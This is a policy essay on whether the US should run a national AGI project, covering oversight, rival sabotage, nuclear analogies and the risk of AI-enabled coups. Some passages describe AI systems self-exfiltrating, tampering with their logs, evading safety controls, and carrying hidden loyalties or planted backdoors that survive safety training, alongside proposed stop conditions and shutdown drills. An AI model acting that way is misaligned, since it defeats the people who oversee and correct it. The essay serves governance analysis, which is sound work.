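The first job cuts of 2025 were smaller than people feared, although that year's cuts are a popular explanation for the shortage of staff. The Biden administration had reported hiring 250 AI specialists by October 2024 and wanted more than 500 in the year to September 2025, according to Lawfare. In February 2025 the Trump administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees still on probation, as new recruits usually are. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the plan would gut the AI Safety Institute. Two weeks later, Axios (2025) counted 73 dismissals across NIST, 42 of them in the offices that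 fund chip factories and none among technical staff.

Rendall and colleagues write that the government dismissed most of its AI employees in early 2025. The article they cite predates the NIST dismissals, so their claim is doubtful, at least for NIST. The threat of dismissal alone could still have done damage, because people with these skills can easily find private-sector jobs.

A merged project could solve the shortage by bringing in the companies' own safety researchers, who are among the best in the world. But it would make independence harder to maintain. In October 2026 the White House was planning to bring over three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to the president's science and cyber advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that this could let politics influence the center's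 findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and money.

CAISI now tests systems that belong to private companies. In a state project, the White House would command both the builders and the testers. The US Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate body, partly because critics thought the two jobs conflicted.

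### Speed, loyalty and dissent

If the armed forces ran the project, its managers would also have the military's incentives. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes him as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" in a military memorandum may mean only agreement between offices, so the quotation doesn't prove that he was willing to deploy AI that disobeys.

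Hegseth spoke more clearly about safety checks. According to an account of the speech by Air University, the Air Force's centre for military education, he listed "test and evaluation" among the barriers he was "blowing up", and "eliminating naysayers" was another of his aims. He also ordered officials to measure how fast they were deploying AI and report at least monthly. A critic writing for Inkstick objected that the Pentagon was measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability.

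Hegseth was talking about getting AI into the armed forces, and he had a point, because military purchasing is slow. Soldiers also have good reasons to want weapons that obey them. But an officer whose career had depended on deploying AI quickly would be an odd choice to decide whether an ambiguous test result should stop a training run.

Unlike companies, the government can also take away dissenters' security clearances. In 1949, J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked his clearance in 1954, after a hearing in which that opposition was part of the case against him. The government voided the decision in 2022, long after his death. A researcher who described a classified AI system in public could also go to prison.

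### What nuclear weapons accidents suggest

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined how secretive, disciplined organizations handle hazards by studying American nuclear weapons accidents and false alarms. He compared two theories. The first holds that organizations can run dangerous technology almost without failure if their leaders put safety first, install backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The second, Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", holds that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread too fast for people to intervene. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory, even though nuclear forces should have been a good example for the first.

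One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and triggered a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

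Safety measures could also create new dangers. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could tell them whether the cause was an attack or just a broken cable. In 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar station and a bomb had exploded, the accident could have looked like the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that officers had reasons to hide errors or blame them on someone junior, so the organization often didn't learn from them.

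Defenders of the military's record can reply that no American nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident. This is a real achievement, because the Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, including crashes and fires. Engineers successfully designed the weapons to withstand such accidents without a nuclear explosion.

Eighty years without an accidental detonation is still weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the risk had been 1% a year, there would be about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one. Some accidents also came very close to causing one. After a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, a government weapons engineer concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of its hydrogen bombs from exploding.

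An AI project would need a better safety record than this, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, might try to get around its safety controls. The Navy's reactors show that a secretive, disciplined program can avoid disaster. One likely reason is that the engineers responsible for reactor safety have a separate chain of command from the captains, who want to sail.

### What a charter would have to contain

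A national project could copy that separation. For state control to keep the system controllable, its charter would need at least four things:

- *Written stop conditions.* The findings that stop a training run could include an agent copying itself to a machine it has no permission to use, or an AI tampering with its own activity logs. People in a hurry can explain away almost any result if they get to choose the threshold afterwards.
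- *Evaluators who answer to someone outside the project.* Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to watch over the nuclear weapons plants. Its staff have clearances, its members publish recommendations, and the energy secretary has to accept or reject these publicly. But the board can't close a plant, and a president can leave its seats empty.
- *Cleared dissent channels.* Researchers would need a way to take classified worries to an inspector general or a committee of Congress without their manager's permission. In July 1945, 70 Manhattan Project scientists signed Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman about the use of the bomb. They sent it up the chain of command, and Truman apparently never saw it before Hiroshima.
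- *A named authority to halt.* One official, with a deputy always on duty, would be able to stop a training run without asking anyone. If five offices shared this power, each might wait for another to act. Restarting should take more signatures than stopping.

The official would also need a reliable way to shut the system down. Barnett and Scher suggest that people inside the project test its procedures through fire drills, war games and simulated whistleblowing. In a shutdown drill, an inspector could give the order at night without warning and time how long the staff took to stop every copy. If they missed one, the managers would learn before a real emergency that they had the authority to order a full shutdown but not the technical means to carry it out.

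Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such checks would last. They argue that competition between companies doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, while a government can reverse a policy. Putting the charter into law would make a reversal harder, though the people in charge could still try to abuse their power.

### How existing proposals compare

The table sets two proposals for a national project, and the government's two main initiatives of autumn 2026, against the four conditions.

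| Proposal | Stop conditions | Outside evaluators | Dissent channels | Authority to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCC's recommendation | None | None | None | None |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | None | A role for Congress | None | Left open |
| White House accord | None reported | External auditors | None reported | None reported |
| Super Intelligence Force | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

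Aschenbrenner at least recognizes that a national project would need checks and balances. He notes that even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. Beyond that, he doesn't specify what the checks should be, and remarks that hardly anyone has worked on them.

The accord comes closest on evaluators, because the companies promised third-party evaluations as well as audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the document is only one page long. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it hadn't released the text when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders couldn't check it for stop conditions.

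The Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report to the president, may yet propose something stronger. Under its charter, it is to consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. This requirement would help officials notice problems but wouldn't give anyone the power to stop them.

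In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the federal AI testing office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The law would make it harder for a president to abolish the office, but its staff would still work for the executive branch.

Independent evaluation is the hardest condition to meet, because the president would command the project and appoint most of the officials who might check it. Congress could have the evaluators answer to it instead, but it would need its own scientists to understand their reports. Congress had such scientists in its Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it closed the office to save about $22 million a year.

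## Would rivals let the project finish?

Congress could bind a national project's managers by law, but not rival governments. Proponents want AGI because they think it would give the United States power over every other state. If Chinese and Russian leaders come to believe this too, they will have a reason to stop the project, and both countries have nuclear weapons. An open attack seems unlikely while most leaders doubt that superintelligence is coming. Covert sabotage is much more likely, but the risk of an open attack grows as leaders become more convinced that AGI would give the United States a decisive advantage.

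### The espionage-or-attack dilemma

Katzke and Futerman reach their dilemma in a few steps:

1. Suppose superintelligence would let its owner defeat nuclear retaliation. An American project would then threaten the survival of China and Russia.
2. If their spies can steal the results, they can keep pace. The United States will have paid for a lead it doesn't have.
3. If their spies can't, they have to accept defeat or stop the project by force.
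4. They have to use that force before the project succeeds, because afterwards it will be too late.

They think a rival could attack without starting an all-out war. It might hack the data centers, hit them with conventional missiles or even use small nuclear weapons, and expect the United States to limit its response because Americans would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. China's official promise never to use nuclear weapons first doesn't cover hacking or conventional missiles.

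The dilemma is a problem for anyone who wants a single guarded site, because better security would make theft harder and so make force more tempting, and concentrating the work would give an attacker fewer places to hit. In practice, espionage would get a rival some of the work but not all of it. A rival that stole enough to stay six months behind might feel safe enough not to attack, and the United States would still be ahead. But a six-month lead would then have to be too short to give the United States a decisive advantage, which was the reason for racing.

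Katzke and Futerman name three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all:

- *Rivals haven't noticed.* If China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, it won't attack. But it won't be racing either, and fear of a Chinese victory was the reason to start.
- *The United States hides its progress.* China could watch the project's electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers, so Katzke and Futerman doubt that it would miss a project close to success.
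- *China expects to win.* It would then have less reason to risk a war. But this requires a very close race, in which the United States has no lead to spend on safety.

Their answer to the first condition is weaker than it looks. Commissioner Kuiken wanted to start early in case China surprised everyone, and that reason holds even if Chinese leaders are uninterested today, as they may well be. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review for the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that more influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. But Delaney also expects China to follow American work closely and to get past American security. Chinese leaders could hardly overlook Congress funding a race to AGI, so the project might end the indifference that had protected it.

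The third condition can't hold for Russia. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads but no realistic chance of winning an AI race, and stolen model weights would be of limited use to it without many more chips. A plan that reassures China by letting it stay close in the race would still leave Russia facing two possible winners.

### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

Some writers think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed.

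Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might start with spies and hackers who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, they could attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. The trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. Each side would hold back because it couldn't expect its own bid to succeed, and because attacking first would invite attacks on its own data centers. Hendrycks et al.'s *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore opposes a Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that such a project wrongly assumes rivals would put up with it.

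Unlike nuclear deterrence, which punishes an attacker by destroying its cities, MAIM works mostly by denial. A country that races to build AGI loses its data centers, but it can rebuild them, so its government might take that risk several times.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), argue that this means the nuclear model fits AI poorly. They expect confrontations over superintelligence that could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because there are no agreed rules. They also doubt that either side could gain a dominant lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that today's gap is a poor guide because an intelligence recursion could widen it very quickly. It adds that Russia would not trust an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful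 purposes. Both points are fair, but a recursion fast enough to widen the gap would also leave rivals very little time to notice and respond.

Detecting a project's progress is a serious problem for rivals. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but not whether people or AI agents are designing the next model. David Abecassis writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that any threat of this kind assumes that outsiders can monitor some level of progress and that stopping a project at that level prevents smarter-than-human AI. A red line at full automation may meet neither condition, because it is hard to detect and could come too late. A limit on the size of data centers would be easier to check, but it would have to apply well before anyone could prove there was a danger.

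Suppose there is a 5% chance that an American project starts an intelligence recursion in a given quarter. Suppose also that Chinese intelligence would detect a recursion 90% of the time and raise a false alarm in 10% of quarters without one. An alarm would be correct only about 32% of the time (0.045 ÷ 0.14), so if Chinese leaders attacked at every alarm, about two attacks in three would be mistakes. But waiting for certainty might mean attacking too late.

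To stop the project, a rival's sabotage would also have to work. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that state hackers have rarely achieved broad and lasting effects, and that they have struggled to predict what an attack would do and to find enough experts for a large one. He argues that AI agents may change this. A rival a few months behind in AI would have such agents too, although the leader would have better ones to defend itself.

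Even successful sabotage would only delay the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. In a close race, however, a delay may be enough to let rivals catch up. If the United States is six months ahead, putting its main data center out of action for six months could remove the lead, provided engineers can't move the work elsewhere. They could copy the model weights to another site in advance, but they would still need enough working chips there to continue the research.

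Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that if every project became very hard to hack or infiltrate, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, and a crisis would be much harder to contain. So the high security a national project would need against spies could remove the safer ways for a rival to interfere.

Rivals would probably try sabotage before missiles, and the project's managers might not recognise it, because large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips. OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a government might need much longer to find out who had ruined a training run. If the managers mistake sabotage for bad luck, it can still slow the project down, but they won't take it as a warning to stop.

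### Why leaders might hold back

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash examine the conditions that push states towards preventive war and apply them to AGI. They rate the danger much lower than Hendrycks and his co-authors do. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. A data center full of researchers looks much less threatening than missiles in Cuba did. Politicians with no experience of superintelligence are also likely to dismiss it as science fiction rather than go to war over it.

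A simple calculation shows how much depends on this disbelief. Let *p* be Chinese leaders' estimate of the chance that the project will let the United States dominate China, *q* their estimate of the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *r* their estimate of the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If they consider domination and nuclear war equally bad and ignore other losses, the expected loss is *p* from waiting and *p*(1 − *q*) + *r* from attacking. They should therefore attack only if *r* is less than *p* × *q*.

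| What Chinese leaders believe | *p* | *q* | Highest risk of nuclear war worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence is probably fiction | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| It is a serious possibility | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| An intelligence explosion has begun | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| It has begun, but the work is spread over many sites | 80% | 10% | 8% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why different kinds of attack need separate estimates. Bombing Virginia would surely carry more than a 1% risk of nuclear war, so sceptical leaders wouldn't do it. A quiet hack might carry a 0.1% risk, and even they could think it worth taking.

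The calculation also creates a problem for people who warn governments about AI. An American president can't easily persuade Congress that AGI will decide the balance of power without also persuading Beijing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the RAND research in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI, and asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how important the technology is or to say little and hope for stability.

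A proponent can answer that the dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, so the United States should shorten it by moving faster. Political scientist Sarah Kreps similarly suggests in the Perry World House collection that faster development could improve stability. But it could end with China learning for certain that it had lost, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack is most likely when a rival's intelligence explosion has become obvious. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, so that risk doesn't always restrain leaders who see the balance of power shifting.

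### Attacks on earlier weapons programmes

States have often thought about attacking a rival's weapons programme, and have sometimes done it.

| Date | Programme | What happened | Did the target have nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | China's first atomic bomb | American officials studied an attack and sounded out Moscow; President Johnson decided against it | No |
| 1969 | China's nuclear forces | A Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to a strike; none followed | Yes |
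| 1981 | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Israel bombed it | No |
| 1983 onwards | American missile defence | The Soviet Union protested and planned countermeasures | Yes |
| 1994 | North Korea's plutonium | The Pentagon planned a strike; the two countries negotiated a freeze | Possibly |
| 2007 | Syria's reactor | Israel bombed it | No |
| 2009–10 | Iran's enrichment | The Stuxnet worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | No |
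| 2025 | Iran's enrichment | Israel and the United States bombed it | No |

In every case where a state went through with an attack, the target had no nuclear weapons. This supports Burdette and Demelash's argument, though there are few cases, and the danger from most of these programmes was that they could have created a new nuclear power, not that they could have disarmed an existing one.

The American missile defence programme is the closest match to a national AGI project. In 1983 President Reagan said he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which would have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate. Soviet leaders made the plan the main obstacle to a deal at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, but they didn't bomb American laboratories. One reason was that their scientists thought cheap decoys and extra missiles could defeat the system. Chinese leaders might similarly respond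 to an AGI project by building more missiles and hiding them better. They would have less reason to hold back if they thought these countermeasures wouldn't be ready in time.

The attacks on Iraq and Iran also show the limits of force. After the attack on Osirak, Iraq secretly started a larger programme, and Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet had wrecked. An attack on an American data centre might likewise persuade Congress to pay for several better-protected ones.

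### What happened in the simulation games

No government has yet faced this decision about AGI, so some researchers have had people act it out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually formed four teams: the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represented two years, and every team chose its policies and research without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then decided what happened, sometimes by rolling dice.

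Five of the 43 games were played at effective altruism conferences, and many people in that movement worry about AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers, and usually had eight to twelve players. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone working in or training for AI development or governance.

The facilitators write, without giving a count, that "in quite a few games" the runner-up attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI. Their example is a joint cyber operation by China and the Chinese company Tencent against Alphabet, Google's parent company. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, China acted over Taiwan mainly because of a shortage of computing power, invading the island and seizing its chip factories. That slowed American companies considerably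 without an attack on American soil.

Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that runners-up regularly turn to direct military conflict. The facilitators support this in their summary, where they write that races often end with the losing side using military action. But the example of such an attack in their detailed findings is a hack, so it is hard to tell how often players used armed force.

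The games also have features that make attacks more likely. The rules assume that radically transformative AI is possible, so no Chinese team could dismiss it as fiction. Military and cyber power count towards winning. A player can attack on the last turn without having to live through the retaliation. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and none in China.

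Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these weaknesses, but say that running the games has made them much more worried about a war over AI. The games can reveal moves that planners have overlooked, such as seizing Taiwan's factories in response to an American lead. They can't show how likely Chinese leaders are to make those moves. A series of games in which retired Chinese officials play their own government would be a better test.

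## Would the United States use a decisive advantage well?

If rivals let the project finish and the system works, the American government would have more power than any government in history. Supporters of a national project mostly assume that the government would use this power well, or at least far better than China would. The United States has shown some restraint in the past, including during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs. But its presidents have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and a superintelligence could remove that need.

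### Three claims that can fail separately

The premise combines three claims:

- *Better values.* Americans and their leaders want a freer and fairer world than the rival's leaders do.
- *Binding institutions.* Congress, the courts, voters and the armed forces could still stop whoever commands the system.
- *Durability.* The values and the institutions would both survive after the United States had won its advantage.

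Commissioner Kuiken said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. Most people in democracies would probably agree, but he was comparing the two countries as they are now. A president can ignore the wishes of decent voters, and a country that has restrained one president can still fail to restrain a later one.

The assumption that the United States would keep using its advantage well becomes harder to defend the longer the advantage lasts. Suppose that in each four-year presidential term there is a 2% chance that someone uses the system to take power permanently. Over ten terms, the chance is about 18%. At 5% a term, it rises to about 40%. These percentages are invented. Voters can normally correct a bad choice four years later, but they might never be able to reverse even one failure of this kind.

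### The case for trusting the United States

Aschenbrenner writes that he doesn't know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in experiment, competition and the correction of errors. A dictator with superintelligence could use robot police and near-perfect lie detection to end all three, while a democracy might leave people free to disagree and change course. Because this argument doesn't rest mainly on American values being right, it gives even someone who dislikes American policy a reason to prefer an American victory.

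He also hopes that democratic allies would help check how the United States used its power. He would add to his offer of shared benefits a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries outside the alliance.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar proposal in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called for an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to a growing circle of countries in return for their support. Eventually its worst adversaries would be so isolated that they would do better to accept the same bargain and stop competing.

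Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. But he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and he thinks the plan would require extraordinarily wise decisions about when to threaten and when to share.

The two offers conflict over interference. Aschenbrenner would guarantee China that the United States won't interfere in its affairs, but Amodei wants democracies to provide AI services that autocracies can't block, which might help dissidents bring down repressive governments. A Chinese leader would surely call that interference. If he took Amodei's essay as a guide to American aims, he would have little reason to believe Aschenbrenner's guarantee.

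In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy would damage American national security, whatever one thinks of American values, because nobody yet knows how to control the AGI that the coalition would be racing to build. His objection concerns an earlier premise, so a reader who thinks alignment is solvable still has to decide whether the winner would behave well.

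A polemical essay in the magazine Current Affairs disputes the claim about values directly. It mocks the idea of good democracies stopping bad autocracies, complaining that the American government had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. This hostile description of one administration doesn't show that China would do better, but it does suggest that many people who would have to live under American dominance wouldn't see it as benevolent.

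The years after 1991 are a fair test of what Amodei hopes to make permanent. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait with the approval of the United Nations and then stopped. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over the objections of France and Germany, to remove weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. Congress had voted to authorise the invasion, so American institutions had worked as the Constitution requires and still didn't prevent a terrible mistake.

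### What defeats an army can also defeat a court

Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance if the United States stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. A system able to overpower China's armed forces could also overpower the American police, the courts and any general who objected, so democracy would depend on the goodwill of the few people who controlled it.

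Aschenbrenner argues that the institutions that restrain the armed forces could also restrain the commanders of a superintelligence. This comparison leaves out how many people it takes to seize power. The armed forces are made up of more than a million people with families, consciences and different politics, and a president who wants to abolish elections has to persuade a large number of them. Aschenbrenner himself writes that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need his employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same is true of a president whose soldiers and officials are machines.

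A national project could prevent a coup by a company's chief executive but make one by a president easier. A presidential coup is fairly clearly the greater danger today, because the government can watch a company and take it over by force if necessary, while no American institution could do the same to a president who had a superintelligence and the army on his side.

### Why machines might not refuse

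On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Some broke in through the windows. But commanders later testified that they hadn't carried out orders to drag the legislators out, and within three hours 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit similarly refused to storm the Russian parliament during a coup in Moscow, and the coup collapsed.

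Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to help him close Congress, and each has an 80% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and a coup may not need all of them. But if copies of one AI model do all 20 jobs, they in effect make a single decision, and the chance that they all obey is 80%.

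This can also work in the public's favor. If developers could train the model to refuse such an order 99% of the time, it would be about as safe as the 20 commanders. It might be safer than people in other ways, because nobody could bribe it or threaten its family. Human soldiers don't always refuse abusive orders. In 1942 the US Army forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from their homes and into camps. The Supreme Court upheld their removal in 1944.

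Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe how someone might take advantage of a machine workforce:

- *Open loyalty to a leader.* A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. He might justify each step as a way to save money or keep up with China.
- *Hidden loyalties.* An insider could train a system to behave lawfully in every test while secretly serving her. If that system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
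- *Exclusive access.* A small group might keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone else could. It could then outmanoeuvre its opponents before it had replaced a single soldier.

A merged national project would make exclusive access more likely, because no other American laboratory would have a comparable system. It would also make a hidden loyalty more valuable to the person who planted it, since the armed forces, the tax office and the courts might all use the same model. Finding one could be difficult. Aschenbrenner cites early experiments in which behaviour that researchers had planted in a model remained after safety training.

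Amodei has become more worried about such abuses since 2024. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wants a coalition of democracies, but he now ranks democracies that lead in AI second only to the Chinese Communist Party among the governments and companies that might misuse it. He fears that too few people would have "fingers on the button", and that one person could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He says the safeguards against this are already eroding in some democracies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him doubting whether our political systems have "the maturity to wield" such power.

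### Systems loyal to the law

The obvious safeguard is to make the system loyal to the law instead of to a person. Katzke and Futerman write that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that rank above its operators' orders, much as a soldier has a duty to refuse an illegal command. Such a system would refuse a president's order to arrest his opponents in Congress. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also recommend auditing systems for hidden loyalties and having several institutions share access to the most capable ones.

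Someone would still have to tell the system what the law is. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised that waterboarding was not torture, and CIA interrogators relied on their advice. A system that accepted the department's opinions as law would have helped the interrogators. If it interpreted the Constitution itself, it might have refused, but it could also refuse a lawful order in the middle of a war. Its designers could limit this danger by letting it decline to act but never resist being switched off. A president could then shut down a military system that disobeyed, but still couldn't make it carry out the order.

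A president might be able to retrain an AI that refuses illegal orders. A general who wants more obedient officers has to dismiss the old ones and find replacements, which takes time and attracts attention. Whoever controls an AI's training could train it to stop refusing in a few days, without telling anyone. A rule against illegal orders is therefore only as strong as the controls on retraining. Congress could require that a court and an official whom the president can't dismiss both approve any change to the system's basic rules. Engineers would have to build the system so that a changed version couldn't run without both approvals.

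Amodei also proposes limits on use. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, and he suggests that branches other than the executive may need to oversee autonomous weapons directly. Existing law may not prevent mass surveillance. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and estimate each citizen's loyalties.

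These safeguards are worth having, and Congress could pass most of them before a project began. Katzke and Futerman worry that a race leaves too little time and openness to get them right. Each safeguard also has a drawback that would matter to a project in a hurry. For example, letting Congress and the courts access the system themselves would give spies more people to target. If a proposal promised the safeguards only after the race was won, the public would have to trust the people whom the safeguards are supposed to restrain. It would be a clearer sign of trouble if a president replaced human commanders with AI before a law specified which orders the AI must refuse.

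### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States was once the only country with the atomic bomb. It dropped two on Japanese cities in August 1945, killing well over 100,000 people. The day after the second, President Truman ordered that nobody drop another without his express authority. The United States remained the only country with the bomb for the next four years and didn't use it again.

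American leaders did less with their nuclear monopoly than an ambitious government might have. They cut the armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947 and then spent some $13 billion on rebuilding Western Europe. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air instead of using force to break the blockade.

American leaders also offered to give up their nuclear monopoly, on conditions. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mines and the plants that make bomb fuel, and inspect every country. The UN would punish violators, and no country could use its veto to protect itself. The United States would destroy its bombs only after this system was working.

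The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy the weapons first and settle the details of inspection afterwards. Soviet leaders could point out that the Baruch Plan let the Americans keep the bomb during the transition, and that the Americans would always know how to make it. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, during the talks. The plan failed in the Security Council. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build his own bomb, so he might well have rejected any plan that stopped him.

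Some Americans wanted to use the atomic monopoly while it lasted. In 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. But successive administrations rejected preventive war. NSC-68, a policy paper that Truman's advisers wrote in 1950, argued against it because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and because it probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender.

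The practical reasons against attacking the Soviet Union were very strong. The United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but would not by itself bring about a surrender. The Red Army might meanwhile have overrun Western Europe.

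A proponent can reasonably take some comfort from this history. American leaders took the moral objections seriously, kept the bomb under civilian control and made at least one serious offer to share authority over it. But restraint is weak evidence of good intentions when an attack would probably have failed. Suppose someone thinks the American government of those years was equally likely to be benevolent or ambitious. Suppose also that a benevolent government would have held back with 95% probability, and an ambitious one with 80%, because a war looked likely to go badly. Seeing the government hold back should then raise her estimate that it was benevolent only from 50% to 54%. If the bombs had been decisive, and an ambitious government would have held back with only 20% probability, the same restraint would raise her estimate to 83%.

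The U.S. atomic monopoly also doesn't show whether institutions would restrain a president at home, because AI could help a president arrest a judge or find out who plans to vote against the government, and an atomic bomb is useless for either.

### What allies could count on

In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Aschenbrenner's model for an alliance, Britain and the United States also promised not to use the bomb against anyone without each other's consent. He doesn't discuss what happened next. In August 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, passed a law that ended the sharing of nuclear secrets with Britain. In 1948 Britain also gave up its right of consent. By then it had decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

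A British or Japanese prime minister might conclude that an ally needs more than a promise. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines what else to ask for. It argues that the project's governing board would, by default, have the final say over which rules an AGI should follow. If an intelligence explosion then gave the project a decisive advantage, the board could become the world's government in practice. The researchers describe the note as unfinished and don't claim this will happen, but they think it is plausible enough to affect how governments should design a project.

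They conclude that this possibility favours a project run by a coalition of democracies over one run by a single government, because if one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. They also want the arrangement to be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after a set number of years, because people could design a better one with more thought and AI's help.

Such a coalition would restrain the United States only if the United States could lose a vote. The table shows approximate shares for a coalition of five countries under different rules. In the last column, the Netherlands has created a billion digital citizens, which Forethought thinks might be possible after AGI.

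| Country | One person, one vote | One country, one vote | One person, one vote, with a billion digital Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 20% | 21% |
| Japan | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 11% | 20% | 4% |
| South Korea | 9% | 20% | 3% |
| Netherlands | 3% | 20% | 64% |

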